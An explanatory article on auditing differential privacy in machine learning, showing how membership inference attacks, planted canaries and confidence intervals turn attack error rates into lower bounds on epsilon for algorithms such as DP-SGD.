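# Privacy auditing with membership tests: how attack success becomes a lower bound on what a trained model leaks

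## What a privacy audit measures

A privacy audit estimates how much a trained machine-learning model, or any other published computation, reveals about the individual records used to produce it. Models memorize parts of their training data, and a person who can query a model can sometimes tell whether a particular medical record, photograph or email was in that data. Differential privacy (DP) is the standard mathematical limit on such leaks, and an auditor tests that limit by attacking the model or computation from the outside. In the notice for its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), the US standards agency NIST describes DP as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset.

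In the smallest audit, the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to include one record in the training set, then trains a model. An attacker who knows the record but not the result of the toss receives the model and guesses whether the record was included. A simple attacker computes the model's loss on the record, which measures how badly the model predicts it, and guesses that the record was included if the loss is low, because models usually fit their training examples better than new ones. The auditor then repeats the process with a new toss and a new training run.

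Suppose 1,000 rounds produce 500 heads and 500 tails, and the attacker guesses heads in 400 of the heads rounds and 100 of the tails rounds. The attacker is right 80% of the time. If the models carried no trace of the record, no attacker could expect to be right more than 50% of the time.

Researchers call this kind of guess a membership inference attack. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) credit Shokri, Stronati, Song and Shmatikov with the name and with the first such attacks on machine-learning systems, though geneticists and cryptographers had built similar tests before. Two rates describe an attack. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the attacker correctly identifies, here 400 out of 500, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly calls members, here 20%.

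### The definition of differential privacy

Write M for a randomized training algorithm and M(D) for the model it produces from a dataset D. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set E of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Neighbouring datasets differ by one unit of data, so the inequality limits how much one unit can change the probability of any outcome. If δ = 0, the data have no influence on the result at ε = 0. At ε = 1, still with δ = 0, one unit can make an outcome at most 2.72 times as likely.

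The slack δ has to be tiny because an algorithm that published each record with probability δ, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. Practitioners therefore keep δ well below one divided by the number of records, so that this algorithm would expose fewer than one record on average.

Definitions of "neighbouring" datasets vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) lists three conventions: adding or removing a record, swapping one record for another, and replacing a record with a blank. A swap amounts to one removal and one addition, so an algorithm with ε = 1 under add/remove may have ε = 2 under swapping. Comparing two values of ε therefore requires knowing the convention behind each. The coin audit matches add/remove. Neighbouring datasets can also differ by everything that one user contributed,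 which gives a much stronger guarantee but is harder to audit.

### How often an attacker can be right

The definition speaks of probabilities of models. An attacker wants the reverse, the probability that the record was in, given the model. Bayes' rule connects them. With a fair coin and δ = 0, an attacker who has seen the model θ should believe that the record was in with probability

Pr[in | θ] = Pr[θ | in] / (Pr[θ | in] + Pr[θ | out]) = 1 / (1 + Pr[θ | out] / Pr[θ | in]).

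The ratio in the last denominator is at least e^−ε because the two training sets are neighbours. So the belief that the record was in cannot exceed 1/(1 + e^−ε) = e^ε/(e^ε + 1). The same argument gives the same bound for the belief that the record was out. Since the bound holds for every model that training could produce, no method of guessing can have an average accuracy above it.

The limit is also attainable. An algorithm could ignore the learning task and print only whether the record was in the training data, giving the correct answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the wrong answer otherwise. This algorithm, which statisticians call randomized response, satisfies the definition exactly, and an attacker who repeats its answer is right with that same probability, which is the limit.

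| ε (with δ = 0) | e^ε | Highest accuracy from even odds | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98.2% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) gives the maximum attack accuracy at ε = 2 as about 86%, though the formula, which the paper also uses, gives 88%. Either figure is uncomfortably high for a setting the paper describes as not uncommon. At ε = 8, the maximum is so high that the guarantee, judged by this formula alone, rules out almost nothing.

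The attacker in the coin audit was right 80% of the time. If that is its true success rate, ε = 1 is ruled out, because it allows at most 73%. The smallest ε that allows 80% is ln 4, or about 1.39. Because the number of rounds is finite, the audit also needs a confidence interval to account for luck.

### The trade-off curve

Accuracy lumps both kinds of mistake together, and the definition limits them separately. Let E be the set of models on which the attacker says "in". The TPR is then the probability of E when the record was in, the FPR is the probability of E when it was out, and the definition reads directly

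TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The same inequality also applies to the models on which the attacker says "out", so the miss rate, 1 − TPR, is at least e^−ε · (1 − δ − FPR).

A graph can show both error rates, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the miss rate on the vertical axis. An attacker who never says "in" sits at the top left, with no false alarms and every member missed, and one who always says "in" sits at the bottom right. Blind guessing gives the straight diagonal between them, and better attacks lie closer to the bottom-left corner, where both error rates are zero. The trade-off curve shows the lowest miss rate that any attacker can reach at each FPR. For an (ε, δ) guarantee, the limiting curve consists of two straight segments. The first starts on the vertical axis at 1 − δ and falls with slope −e^ε until the two error rates are equal, at (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). The second continues from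 there with the shallower slope −e^−ε and meets the horizontal axis at 1 − δ. At ε = 1, the segments meet at 27% false alarms and 27% misses, which corresponds to the 73% accuracy in the table.

The graph also shows why accuracy is a poor summary of an attack. A few confident, correct identifications can be stronger evidence of a leak than many less reliable ones, even when accuracy is lower. Suppose the attacker in the coin audit becomes more cautious, says "in" only when the loss is very low, and now has a TPR of 30% at an FPR of 2%. Accuracy falls from 80% to 64%, but the TPR is now 15 times the FPR, up from 4 times, which rules out any ε below ln 15, about 2.71.

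Real algorithms rarely have a trade-off curve made of two straight lines. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proposed a family of smooth curves with a single parameter, μ. Picture a machine that draws one number from a bell curve with variance 1, centred at 0 if the record was out and at μ if it was in. An algorithm is μ-GDP if telling member from non-member is at least as hard as guessing the centre from that one number. In symbols, with Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the miss rate at a false positive rate α is at least

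G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ^−1(1 − α) − μ).

Dong and his co-authors regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. An attacker can keep both error rates down to about 7% at μ = 3 and about 0.1% at μ = 6. The two versions of the coin attack gave very different values of ε, but their values of μ are close, at 1.68 and 1.53.

A μ-GDP guarantee is equivalent to a whole list of (ε, δ) guarantees, one for each ε, with

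δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For μ = 1, the list of (ε, δ) pairs includes (1, 0.127), (2, 0.021) and (4, 0.00005), all of which hold for the same algorithm. An ε reported alone is therefore easy to misread, as Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*. In their conversion table, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10^−9 is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10^−5.

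### Post-processing

The attacker never touches the training data directly. The attacker computes the model's loss, compares it with a threshold and guesses. Each of these steps is post-processing, meaning computation on a private output that does not go back to the private data. Post-processing cannot increase ε or push a trade-off curve closer to the bottom-left corner, because any set of guesses corresponds to a set of models that would lead to those guesses, and the privacy definition already covers every set of models.

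A privacy guarantee for a model also covers anything computed from the model alone, including an attacker's guesses, so guesses more accurate than the guarantee allows refute it. Likewise, a leak found in a rounded score or a single predicted label is also a leak of the model. Finding no leak in such an output doesn't show that the model has none, because processing can discard information. An attacker who sees only a label may find nothing even when an attacker with the full weights would find a great deal.

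### DP-SGD

Most audits in machine learning concern differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a small batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, which is the direction in which the model's weights should move to reduce the error on that example. It then moves the weights a little along the average. DP-SGD first clips the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed length c to that length, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σc to their sum. After clipping, one example can shift the sum by at most c, and the noise makes a shift of that size harder to detect. If every batch contained the entire dataset, a single step would be μ-GDP with μ = 1/σ. In practice, each example enters a batch at random with some small probability q. This improves privacy because the example is absent from most steps, but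 each additional step weakens it. A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total privacy loss from q, σ and the number of steps.

*The Secret Sharer* (2018) provided early evidence that the noise limits memorization. In its experiments, models trained with DP-SGD did not memorize a secret in their training data, though training ran 10 to 100 times slower.

The accountant can compute the full trade-off curve, which affects how alarming a given ε should look. Gomez and colleagues took the settings of an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs with a stated guarantee of ε = 8 at δ = 10^−5. At an FPR of 10%, the full curve caps the TPR of any attack at 61%, while the (ε, δ) pair alone gives a cap of 99.95%. The curve is almost exactly Gaussian, with μ = 1.57. Their rule of thumb is that with σ ≥ 2 and at least 400 steps, describing DP-SGD by μ alone overstates the largest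 possible gap between TPR and FPR by no more than two percentage points.

### Upper bounds from proofs, lower bounds from attacks

The accountant's ε is an upper bound on the true privacy loss, backed by a proof that covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, every outcome and every attacker. An attack uses one record, one scoring method and one threshold. If it does better than some ε allows, the true loss must be larger than that ε. A single attack cannot establish an upper bound, so the audit gives only a lower bound, which the auditor states at a chosen confidence level.

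A failed attack proves very little. An attacker who ignores the model and guesses by tossing a coin has equal TPR and FPR, and so gets a lower bound of zero even if the model stores its training set word for word. The systematization by Annamalai and colleagues therefore overstates the case when it tells programmers and clients that an auditor's failure to refute a guarantee assures them, at some level of confidence, that the guarantee holds. The confidence level applies to the lower bound and is not the probability that no better attack exists. Jagielski and colleagues are more cautious. They call it hopeless to anticipate all future attacks, and compare auditing to cryptanalysis, where attempts to break ciphers inform their design but never certify them.

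If the audit bound exceeds the claimed guarantee and the statistics are sound, there is a fault somewhere. The mathematics may be wrong, or the program may not do what the mathematics assumes. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) lists miscalibrated noise and faulty batch sampling among the common causes. Such faults are not rare. Annamalai and colleagues report that manual analysis of the Sparse Vector Technique, a well-known method for answering many queries privately, found that most of its implementations were not differentially private.

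Far more often, the audit bound is below the claim, and the gap has several possible causes. The proof may be loose, or the attack may be weak. The dataset may be less vulnerable than the worst case the proof has to cover. The attacker may also see less than the proof assumes, since the usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes an adversary who sees the model after every training step, and few real attackers can. For DP-SGD, a loose proof is now the least likely of these causes, at least against that strong adversary. Gomez and colleagues point out that modern privacy accountants nearly match the lower bounds from audits in which the attacker may choose the entire training set.

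Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* that the same auditing procedure applies to models trained without differential privacy. These models have no claimed upper bound to compare with, so the lower bound serves on its own as a measure of demonstrated leakage.

### Why ε belongs to the algorithm

Strictly, ε is a property of the training algorithm, not of a trained model, although people often speak of "a model with ε = 8". The definition of ε fixes the datasets, so all the probability comes from the noise the algorithm draws and the batches it picks. A finished model is a file of numbers with no randomness left in it. Suppose one program ignores its data and always outputs the same weights, while another outputs those same weights if a certain patient is in the dataset and different ones if not. The first has an ε of zero and the second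 has no finite ε, but given only a file with those weights, nobody could tell which program made it.

This is why the auditor in the coin example trained 1,000 models. One model with one coin toss gives only one guess. Other designs use less computation by training a single model and tossing a separate coin for each of many records, but their bound still applies to the algorithm.

Some researchers find this unsatisfying because a company usually releases one model, and that model is the one that affects its customers. *Probing the Transition to Dataset-Level Privacy in ML Models* (2023) calls the privacy of the training mechanism irrelevant once a single model is in use, and argues for a measure specific to the model. "Irrelevant" is too strong, since a person must decide whether to hand over a record before the model exists, when any assurance can come only from the algorithm.

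Leakage can also be measured for a single trained model, but the result is a different quantity from the algorithm's DP guarantee. In *Epsilon*, Negoescu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) hold the model fixed, so the randomness comes from drawing a test point from either the training set or the wider population. They then compare the model's losses on the two groups with a formula borrowed from DP. Their metric works even for boosted decision trees trained without any randomness, where a lower bound on the DP guarantee is meaningless because no finite guarantee exists. They also prove that the corresponding lower bound for the algorithm is at most the logarithm of the average of e raised to the metric, taken over all the models that the algorithm might produce. A low score for one model is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm, since other models it produces may score far higher.

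Models with the same ε can also behave very differently. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned language models with DP-SGD, varying the batch size, number of steps and learning rate while adjusting the noise to keep the guarantee the same. They kept only the models that had learned their task well. One experiment fine-tuned Llama-2-7b, a language model from 2023, on fictional author profiles in which each author's genre was the secret. At ε = 8, some settings produced models that named the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others produced models that got hardly any right.

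Strictly, each setting is a different algorithm, and results varied much less between runs of the same setting than between settings. The result therefore shows that algorithms with the same upper bound on leakage can leak different amounts. The experimenters had also enlarged the dataset fourfold by paraphrasing, which spreads one author's genre over several records, while ε here limits the influence of only one record. Hu and colleagues warn that if a regulator tests a model trained at ε = 8, finds its behaviour acceptable, and approves every model with ε of 8 or less, another approved model could still reveal far more than the one tested.

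## From attack error rates to a lower bound on ε

The easiest audit to convert into a bound on ε is a multi-run audit. The auditor trains many models independently, half on a fixed dataset and half on the same dataset plus one extra record, called a canary, which is planted to test whether it can be detected. As in the coin audit, the attacker scores each model and guesses "in" if the score passes a threshold. The auditor has to fix that threshold beforehand, since picking the most successful one afterwards inflates the bound. The training runs also have to be separate, because guesses about many canaries in one model are correlated and need different mathematics.

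Such an audit counts the true positives among the models trained with the canary and the false positives among the models trained without it.

### Inverting the definition

Differential privacy limits the TPR to e^ε · FPR + δ. It limits the true negative rate (TNR), which is 1 − FPR, in the same way: TNR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ, where the false negative rate (FNR) is the miss rate. Solving both inequalities for ε gives

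ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR) and ε ≥ ln((TNR − δ) / FNR).

Both statements hold for any (ε, δ)-private algorithm, so the auditor keeps the larger value. If neither value is above zero, the bound is zero. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives the same pair for datasets that differ by a whole user's data instead of one record.

The second formula needs no extra training runs, and it sometimes gives a much stronger bound. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of an attacker with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 40%. With δ = 0, the first formula gives ln 2, or 0.69, and the second gives ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3, or 1.10. They prove that the second formula gives the stronger bound whenever TPR and FPR add up to more than 1. In that case, the attacker guesses "in" so often that its "out" guesses reveal more.

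### Why raw rates mislead

The two formulas hold for the true error rates, which an auditor could learn exactly only by training infinitely many models. Observed rates can be far from the true ones, and when the denominator of the ratio is small, even a small error in it can greatly change the logarithm.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, describe an extreme case in which an attacker says "in" for only one model in the audit and happens to be right. With N models on each side, the observed TPR is 1/N and the observed FPR is zero. If 1/N is larger than δ, the first formula gives an infinite ε. Two more training runs could add one false positive and one miss. Both rates would then be 1/(N + 1), and the audit would provide no evidence of a leak.

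### Clopper–Pearson limits

The remedy is to replace each observed rate with the least favourable value that the data reasonably allow. A high TPR and a low FPR raise the lower bound on ε, so the auditor needs a lower limit for the TPR and an upper limit for the FPR. Most auditors compute these limits with the Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934.

If an attacker makes x false positives in n runs, the upper limit is the true rate at which x or fewer would turn up with only some small probability, say 2.5%. The lower limit for the TPR is the true rate at which the observed number of true positives or more would turn up with the same small probability. Statistical software finds both from the beta distribution. Writing B(p; a, b) for the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability p, the limits for x successes in n runs at tail probability t are

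upper = B(1 − t; x + 1, n − x) and lower = B(t; x, n − x + 1).

The method works directly with the binomial distribution, so it stays valid for very small counts, where the familiar bell-curve approximation breaks down.

The bound on ε fails only if at least one of the two limits is wrong. To keep the total risk of failure at or below γ, auditors usually allow each limit a risk of γ/2, as *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) does. For 95% confidence in the bound, each limit must hold with 97.5% confidence. This is only slightly stricter than necessary when the runs are independent, since each limit could then have a risk of 2.53% instead of 2.5%. Using both formulas doesn't require a further split, because the lower limit for the TNR is 1 minus the upper limit for the FPR, and the upper limit for the FNR is 1 minus the lower limit for the TPR.

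Take an audit with 1,000 models per side and δ = 10^−5, in which the attacker scores 200 true positives and 10 false positives. The observed rates are 20% and 1%, and the point estimate is ln 20, or 3.0. The 97.5% lower limit for the TPR is 17.6%, and the 97.5% upper limit for the FPR is 1.83%. The audit bound is therefore

ln((0.1756 − 0.00001) / 0.0183) ≈ 2.26.

The second formula gives ln(0.982/0.824), or about 0.17, because this attacker usually guesses "out" whether or not the canary was there. Nearly all of the drop from 3.0 to 2.26 comes from uncertainty about the FPR, because the auditor saw only ten false positives and the true rate could plausibly be almost twice the observed one.

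The bounds from the coin audit, with 500 rounds on each side, shrink in the same way. The bound falls from 1.39 to about 1.16 for the attacker who was right 80% of the time, and from 2.71 to about 1.96 for the cautious attacker, who had a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 2%.

These limits also prevent a few lucky guesses from producing a positive bound. With 1,000 models per side, an attacker with no false positives needs at least nine true positives before the bound rises above zero. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that with one false positive, even eleven true positives give a bound of zero, although the raw estimate is ln 11 (about 2.4). Training more models does not help if the counts stay the same.

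The 95% confidence level describes the auditing procedure. As Dorseuil and colleagues explain, if many auditors ran the same audit independently, at least 95% of their bounds would lie at or below the true ε. The true ε is a fixed number, so an auditor who obtains a bound of 2.26 cannot say that ε has a 95% chance of being above 2.26. But the guarantee requires no assumption about how the algorithm works or which values of ε are likely. Jagielski and colleagues stress that the only randomness comes from the training runs.

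Tramèr and colleagues used this conversion to refute a published guarantee of ε = 0.21 at δ = 10^−5 for Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. They audited its code by training 100,000 models on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same images plus a mislabelled one. Their attack produced 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives, which gives a point estimate of 3.34 for ε. The lower bound would have been about 3.17 at 95% confidence. They instead allowed an error probability of only one in ten billion, and the bound was still 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. The guarantee failed because a programming error made the noise too small by a factor equal to the batch size. They estimated that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

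### The ceiling set by the number of models

Even a perfect attacker cannot certify an arbitrarily large ε. If all n models with the canary are true positives and none of the others is a false positive, the lower limit for the TPR is (γ/2)^(1/n), and the upper limit for the FPR is 1 minus that number. Call the first number a. The highest bound the audit can reach is then

ln((a − δ) / (1 − a)) ≈ ln(n / ln(2/γ)).

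For n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, a is 0.9963 and the ceiling is about 5.6. With 500 models per side and 99% confidence, Jagielski and colleagues get a ceiling of 4.54. Some of their audits reached it on models trained without noise on shopping records, for which no finite ε holds. A bound at the ceiling therefore means that the auditor trained too few models to establish a higher one, and the true ε could be anything above it.

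The table compares the ceiling with the bound for the attack in the worked example, assuming the observed rates stay at 20% and 1%. All figures use 95% confidence and δ = 10^−5.

| Models per side | Bound at TPR 20%, FPR 1% | Ceiling (perfect attack) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | 3.28 |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | 5.60 |
| 10,000 | 2.76 | 7.90 |
| 100,000 | 2.92 | 10.21 |

With more models, the bound for this attack approaches 3.0 but never exceeds it. A higher bound requires a better attack or a stricter threshold. Even for an attack that makes no errors, the bound grows only with the logarithm of n, so each additional unit of ε requires 2.7 times as many models. Certifying ε = 8, a common setting in private training, takes about 11,000 models on each side with such an attack.

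### The Gaussian route

The two direct formulas make no use of how the algorithm adds its noise. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, and Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, showed how much an auditor can gain from knowing this. Solving the μ-GDP limit on the miss rate for μ gives

μ ≥ Φ^−1(1 − FPR) − Φ^−1(FNR).

The auditor uses the upper limits for both error rates. In the worked example these are 1.83% and 82.4%, so μ is at least 2.09 − 0.93, or about 1.16. To convert this to an ε, the auditor uses the formula for δ(ε) under μ-GDP to find the ε that matches the chosen δ. For δ = 10^−5, this gives an ε of about 5.2, compared with 2.26 by the direct route from the same models.

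The difference comes from extrapolation. On a Gaussian trade-off curve, the ratio of TPR to FPR keeps growing as the attacker's threshold becomes stricter, and ε depends on the far end of the curve. For the direct formula to reach 5.2 on the curve with μ = 1.16, the attacker would need a threshold with an FPR of about two in ten million and a TPR of about five in 100,000. An audit with 1,000 models per side cannot observe events that rare. The Gaussian route measures the curve where events are common and infers the rest from its known shape.

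Nasr and colleagues illustrate the same point with a Gaussian mechanism that has ε = 1 at δ = 10^−5. For an attack with an FPR of 23% and the lowest miss rate the mechanism allows, the direct formula estimates ε at only 0.3, even with unlimited observations. No attack can do better at that FPR, so the whole shortfall comes from the conversion from error rates to ε. In their audit of DP-SGD with a worst-case dataset, the direct formula needed 100 million observations to come close to the proven ε, while the Gaussian route needed about 1,000.

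Dorseuil and colleagues prefer the Gaussian route for its tighter bounds. This choice is sound when the algorithm's trade-off curve is Gaussian. For other algorithms, the bound on μ is still valid, in the sense that no smaller μ can describe the algorithm, but the conversion from μ to ε can fail. For example, randomized response outputs only a noisy answer about the record's membership. With ε = 2, its two error rates are both 11.9%, which gives μ = 2.36. Converting at δ = 10^−5 then gives an ε of about 12.3, although the true ε is 2. More runs would not correct this, because the error comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

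Actual private training also departs from the Gaussian shape, though less drastically. Modi and colleagues prove that two ordinary features of DP-SGD can break the Gaussian assumption. One is random batch sampling. If a record enters the computation only half the time, the attacker has to tell a single bell curve from an even mixture of two, and no value of μ describes that task. The other is releasing only the final model. Auditors often defend the assumption with a central limit theorem, which says that the combined trade-off curve of many small private steps approaches a Gaussian one, but its proof relies on an attacker who sees every step. Modi and colleagues therefore treat the Gaussian figure as a heuristic and also report the weaker direct bound.

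Randomly sampling records can also make the Gaussian method underestimate leakage. When the curve is exactly Gaussian, every threshold gives the same μ, apart from sampling error. In *Auditing Differential Privacy Guarantees Using Density Estimation*, Koskela and Mohammadi (2024) tested a case where the record was included a quarter of the time and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. The correct μ was about 2.5, but the estimate changed with the threshold and was largest at very low false positive rates, where the confidence limits are wide. Even with 100,000 samples, the estimate was not close to the correct value.

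Their alternative is to sort the scores from each side into histogram bins. For a given ε, the auditor takes each bin's share of the scores with the canary, subtracts e^ε times its share of the scores without it, and adds up the positive differences. With exact shares, the total is a lower bound on the algorithm's δ at that ε. A threshold attack is the special case with two bins. Using more bins captures more of the curve without assuming a particular form of noise, but the auditor must estimate more proportions from the same runs.

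Some auditors avoid the question by using only the direct formulas. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) uses them for a version of DP-SGD that shuffles the data into batches instead of sampling each batch at random, because nobody had worked out a tight trade-off curve for that version.

### Why accuracy and AUC convert poorly

Many papers on membership inference report only an attack's accuracy or its AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Both measures give lower bounds on ε. With δ = 0 and even odds of membership, an accuracy of A implies ε ≥ ln(A/(1 − A)). The same formula works for AUC because, for a given ε, the maximum AUC equals the maximum accuracy, which can be checked by computing the area under the two straight segments of the trade-off curve.

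The resulting bounds are valid but usually very small. The attacker in the worked example guessed correctly in 1,190 of 2,000 cases, an accuracy of 59.5%, which converts to an ε of 0.38. The TPR and FPR of the same guesses give a point estimate of 3.0.

A more extreme case is a faulty program that prints the canary in 1% of its runs and otherwise ignores it. This program has no finite ε for any δ below 1%. Yet the best possible attack on it reaches 50.5% accuracy and an AUC of 0.505, and either figure converts to an ε of 0.02.

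The same discrepancy shows up with real models. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) presents an auditing toolkit from Meta and demonstrates it on an image classifier trained without differential privacy. The paper's stronger attack has an accuracy of 57.4% and an AUC of 0.607, which convert to ε values of 0.30 and 0.44. At a threshold where the attack identifies 1% of the members, the paper reports an empirical ε of 2.37. That number is better read as an estimate than as an audit bound. The toolkit computes intervals by resampling the attack scores and reports their largest upper end over all thresholds as the final "empirical epsilon", but a lower bound has to come from the lower end.

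### Bayesian intervals

Clopper–Pearson limits make the audit bound cautious, so the audit needs more training runs. The bound assumes that the TPR is at its lower limit and the FPR is at its upper limit at the same time, although the data make that combination less likely than either extreme alone. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* by considering the two error rates together.

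Their method starts with a prior, a probability distribution for what the auditor believes about each error rate before the audit. They use the Jeffreys prior, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/2, which is a standard choice when little is known. After k errors in n runs, the updated distribution for that error rate is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1/2 and n − k + 1/2. Multiplying the distributions for the two error rates gives a joint distribution over all pairs of false positive and false negative rates. For each ε, the auditor adds up the probability of all pairs that (ε, δ)-privacy allows. This total rises from 0 towards 1 as ε grows, and they treat it as the probability that the true value is at most ε. A 90% credible interval runs from the ε where the total reaches 5% to the ε where it reaches 95%.

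In one worked example, an attacker makes 35 misses and 25 false positives on 100 cases of each kind. Separate intervals for the two error rates give a range for ε of 0.295 to 1.489, while the joint method, using the same prior, gives 0.522 to 1.268. In experiments on text and image classifiers, with 1,000 samples each, the joint intervals were 34% to 40% narrower than those from Clopper–Pearson limits. To estimate ε to within 0.15 for an attack with 60% accuracy, the joint method needed about 500 samples and Clopper–Pearson about 1,500. For the audit with 200 true positives and 10 false positives, the joint method puts the 5% point for ε at about 2.5, compared with the Clopper–Pearson lower bound of 2.26.

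Part of the advantage over earlier audits comes from using one-sided limits, which don't require a Bayesian method. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that those audits used two-sided intervals, which assign half of the permitted error to a limit that the lower bound doesn't use. For a perfect attack on 1,000 models per side at 90% confidence, two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals give a lower bound on ε of 5.6, one-sided limits give 5.81, and one-sided limits based on the Jeffreys prior give 6.25.

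The upper end of any of these intervals applies only to the attack the auditor used, so it is not an upper bound on the algorithm's ε.

A 90% credible interval contains ε with 90% probability, given the prior and the observed counts. That is closer to what most people want to know, but it does not guarantee that the method will be wrong at most 10% of the time for every algorithm an auditor might meet. For example, after no false positives in 1,000 runs, the Jeffreys prior gives a 95% probability that the FPR is below 0.192%. If the true FPR is 0.2%, however, an auditor has a 13.5% chance of seeing no false positives, and the limit is then too low. The Clopper–Pearson limit at the same level is 0.3%, which covers the true rate.

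Nasr and colleagues therefore warn that comparing the two kinds of bound may be slightly unfair. They also question whether the numerical approximation in the Bayesian method keeps the lower bound valid, although they go on to adapt the method to the Gaussian route. The Katz-log interval bounds the ratio of the two rates directly and needs fewer models, but they say it is unclear whether the interval remains valid when δ > 0.

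An auditor who wants to compare several training settings on a limited budget can reasonably use Bayesian intervals. An auditor who claims that a developer's software breaks its guarantee needs Clopper–Pearson limits and the direct formulas, because the developer could otherwise dispute the prior or the assumed shape of the noise.

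## Choosing what to plant and what the auditor may see

Before training starts, the auditor chooses what to plant as the canary and how much of the training process to show the attacker. How much leakage the attack finds depends mostly on these two choices. A DP-SGD guarantee covers every possible record and an attacker who sees every update, so the bound is still valid if the auditor plants the most detectable canary and shows the attacker every update. However, such a bound describes the worst case and may be a poor guide to what an outsider could learn about an ordinary customer.

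### Canaries

The simplest canary is a natural record, which the auditor draws at random from the same source as the rest of the training data. The resulting bound describes the exposure of a typical person and is usually small. For example, a model trained on thousands of handwritten sevens will predict one more seven well whether or not it trained on that one. People with unusual records can be far more exposed, but a random draw seldom picks them.

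An auditor can imitate an unusual record by mislabelling an ordinary one, for example by labelling a photograph of a cat "truck". No other record would teach the model to call this cat a truck, so a low loss on the pair is strong evidence that the model trained on it.

Auditors can also invent the input, and they often use a blank image because it looks like nothing else in the data. Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose one in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* because earlier auditors had obtained their tightest results with it. But Modi and colleagues could not use a blank record with Purchase-100, a set of shopping histories, because a row of zeros sends no signal through the simple network they trained. They planted a row of random numbers instead.

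DP-SGD makes some obvious canaries useless. A typical poisoned record works by producing a huge gradient, but clipping limits every gradient to the same maximum length. Jagielski and colleagues tried a standard poison, a white square in the corner of an image, on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing photographs. The resulting lower bound was at most 0.11, even when they trained without noise and so had no finite privacy guarantee.

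After clipping, the direction of a gradient matters more than its original length. The ClipBKD canary therefore points in the direction in which the training data vary least. The auditor finds this direction with a singular value decomposition, scales the canary to the size of a normal record, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The other records contribute little along that direction, so the canary's effect is easier to detect.

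Modi and colleagues compared several canaries on the same kinds of network, with a claimed guarantee of ε = 10 and 400 models per audit. Their adversarial canary is a natural image that they altered slightly, step by step, until a model assigned it to a chosen class.

| Canary | Bound on MNIST | Bound on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.47 |
| Adversarial image | 3.03 | 1.14 |
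| ClipBKD | 3.46 | 2.93 |

On CIFAR-10, changing only the planted record raised the lower bound on leakage sixfold. An auditor who had tried only mislabelled images would have made the algorithm look much safer.

A gradient canary is even stronger. The auditor gives the training program a gradient of their choice instead of planting a record, perhaps a gradient that no real record could produce. This threat is realistic in federated learning, where participants compute gradients on their own devices and send them in. When one organization computes all the gradients, an outsider cannot insert one, so the bound is mainly a test of the proof and the code.

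The auditor can also choose the rest of the dataset, as Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) did in the strongest attack in *Adversary Instantiation*. This attack shows what the mathematics permits, but such datasets can ruin the model for its intended task.

Planting several copies of a canary makes it easier to detect, but the auditor must then convert the result into a bound for one record. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records, so Jagielski and colleagues divide the result by k. If eight copies support a bound of 2.4, the bound for one record is 0.3. In audits of language models, the canary is a passage of text, and in user-level audits it is everything one invented user contributes.

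### Access to the training process

The attacker may see every noisy update, only the final weights, or only the model's answers to queries. Papers use "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently for these levels of access. For instance, Annamalai and De Cristofaro call their audit black-box, although the attacker receives the final weights and uses them only to compute a loss.

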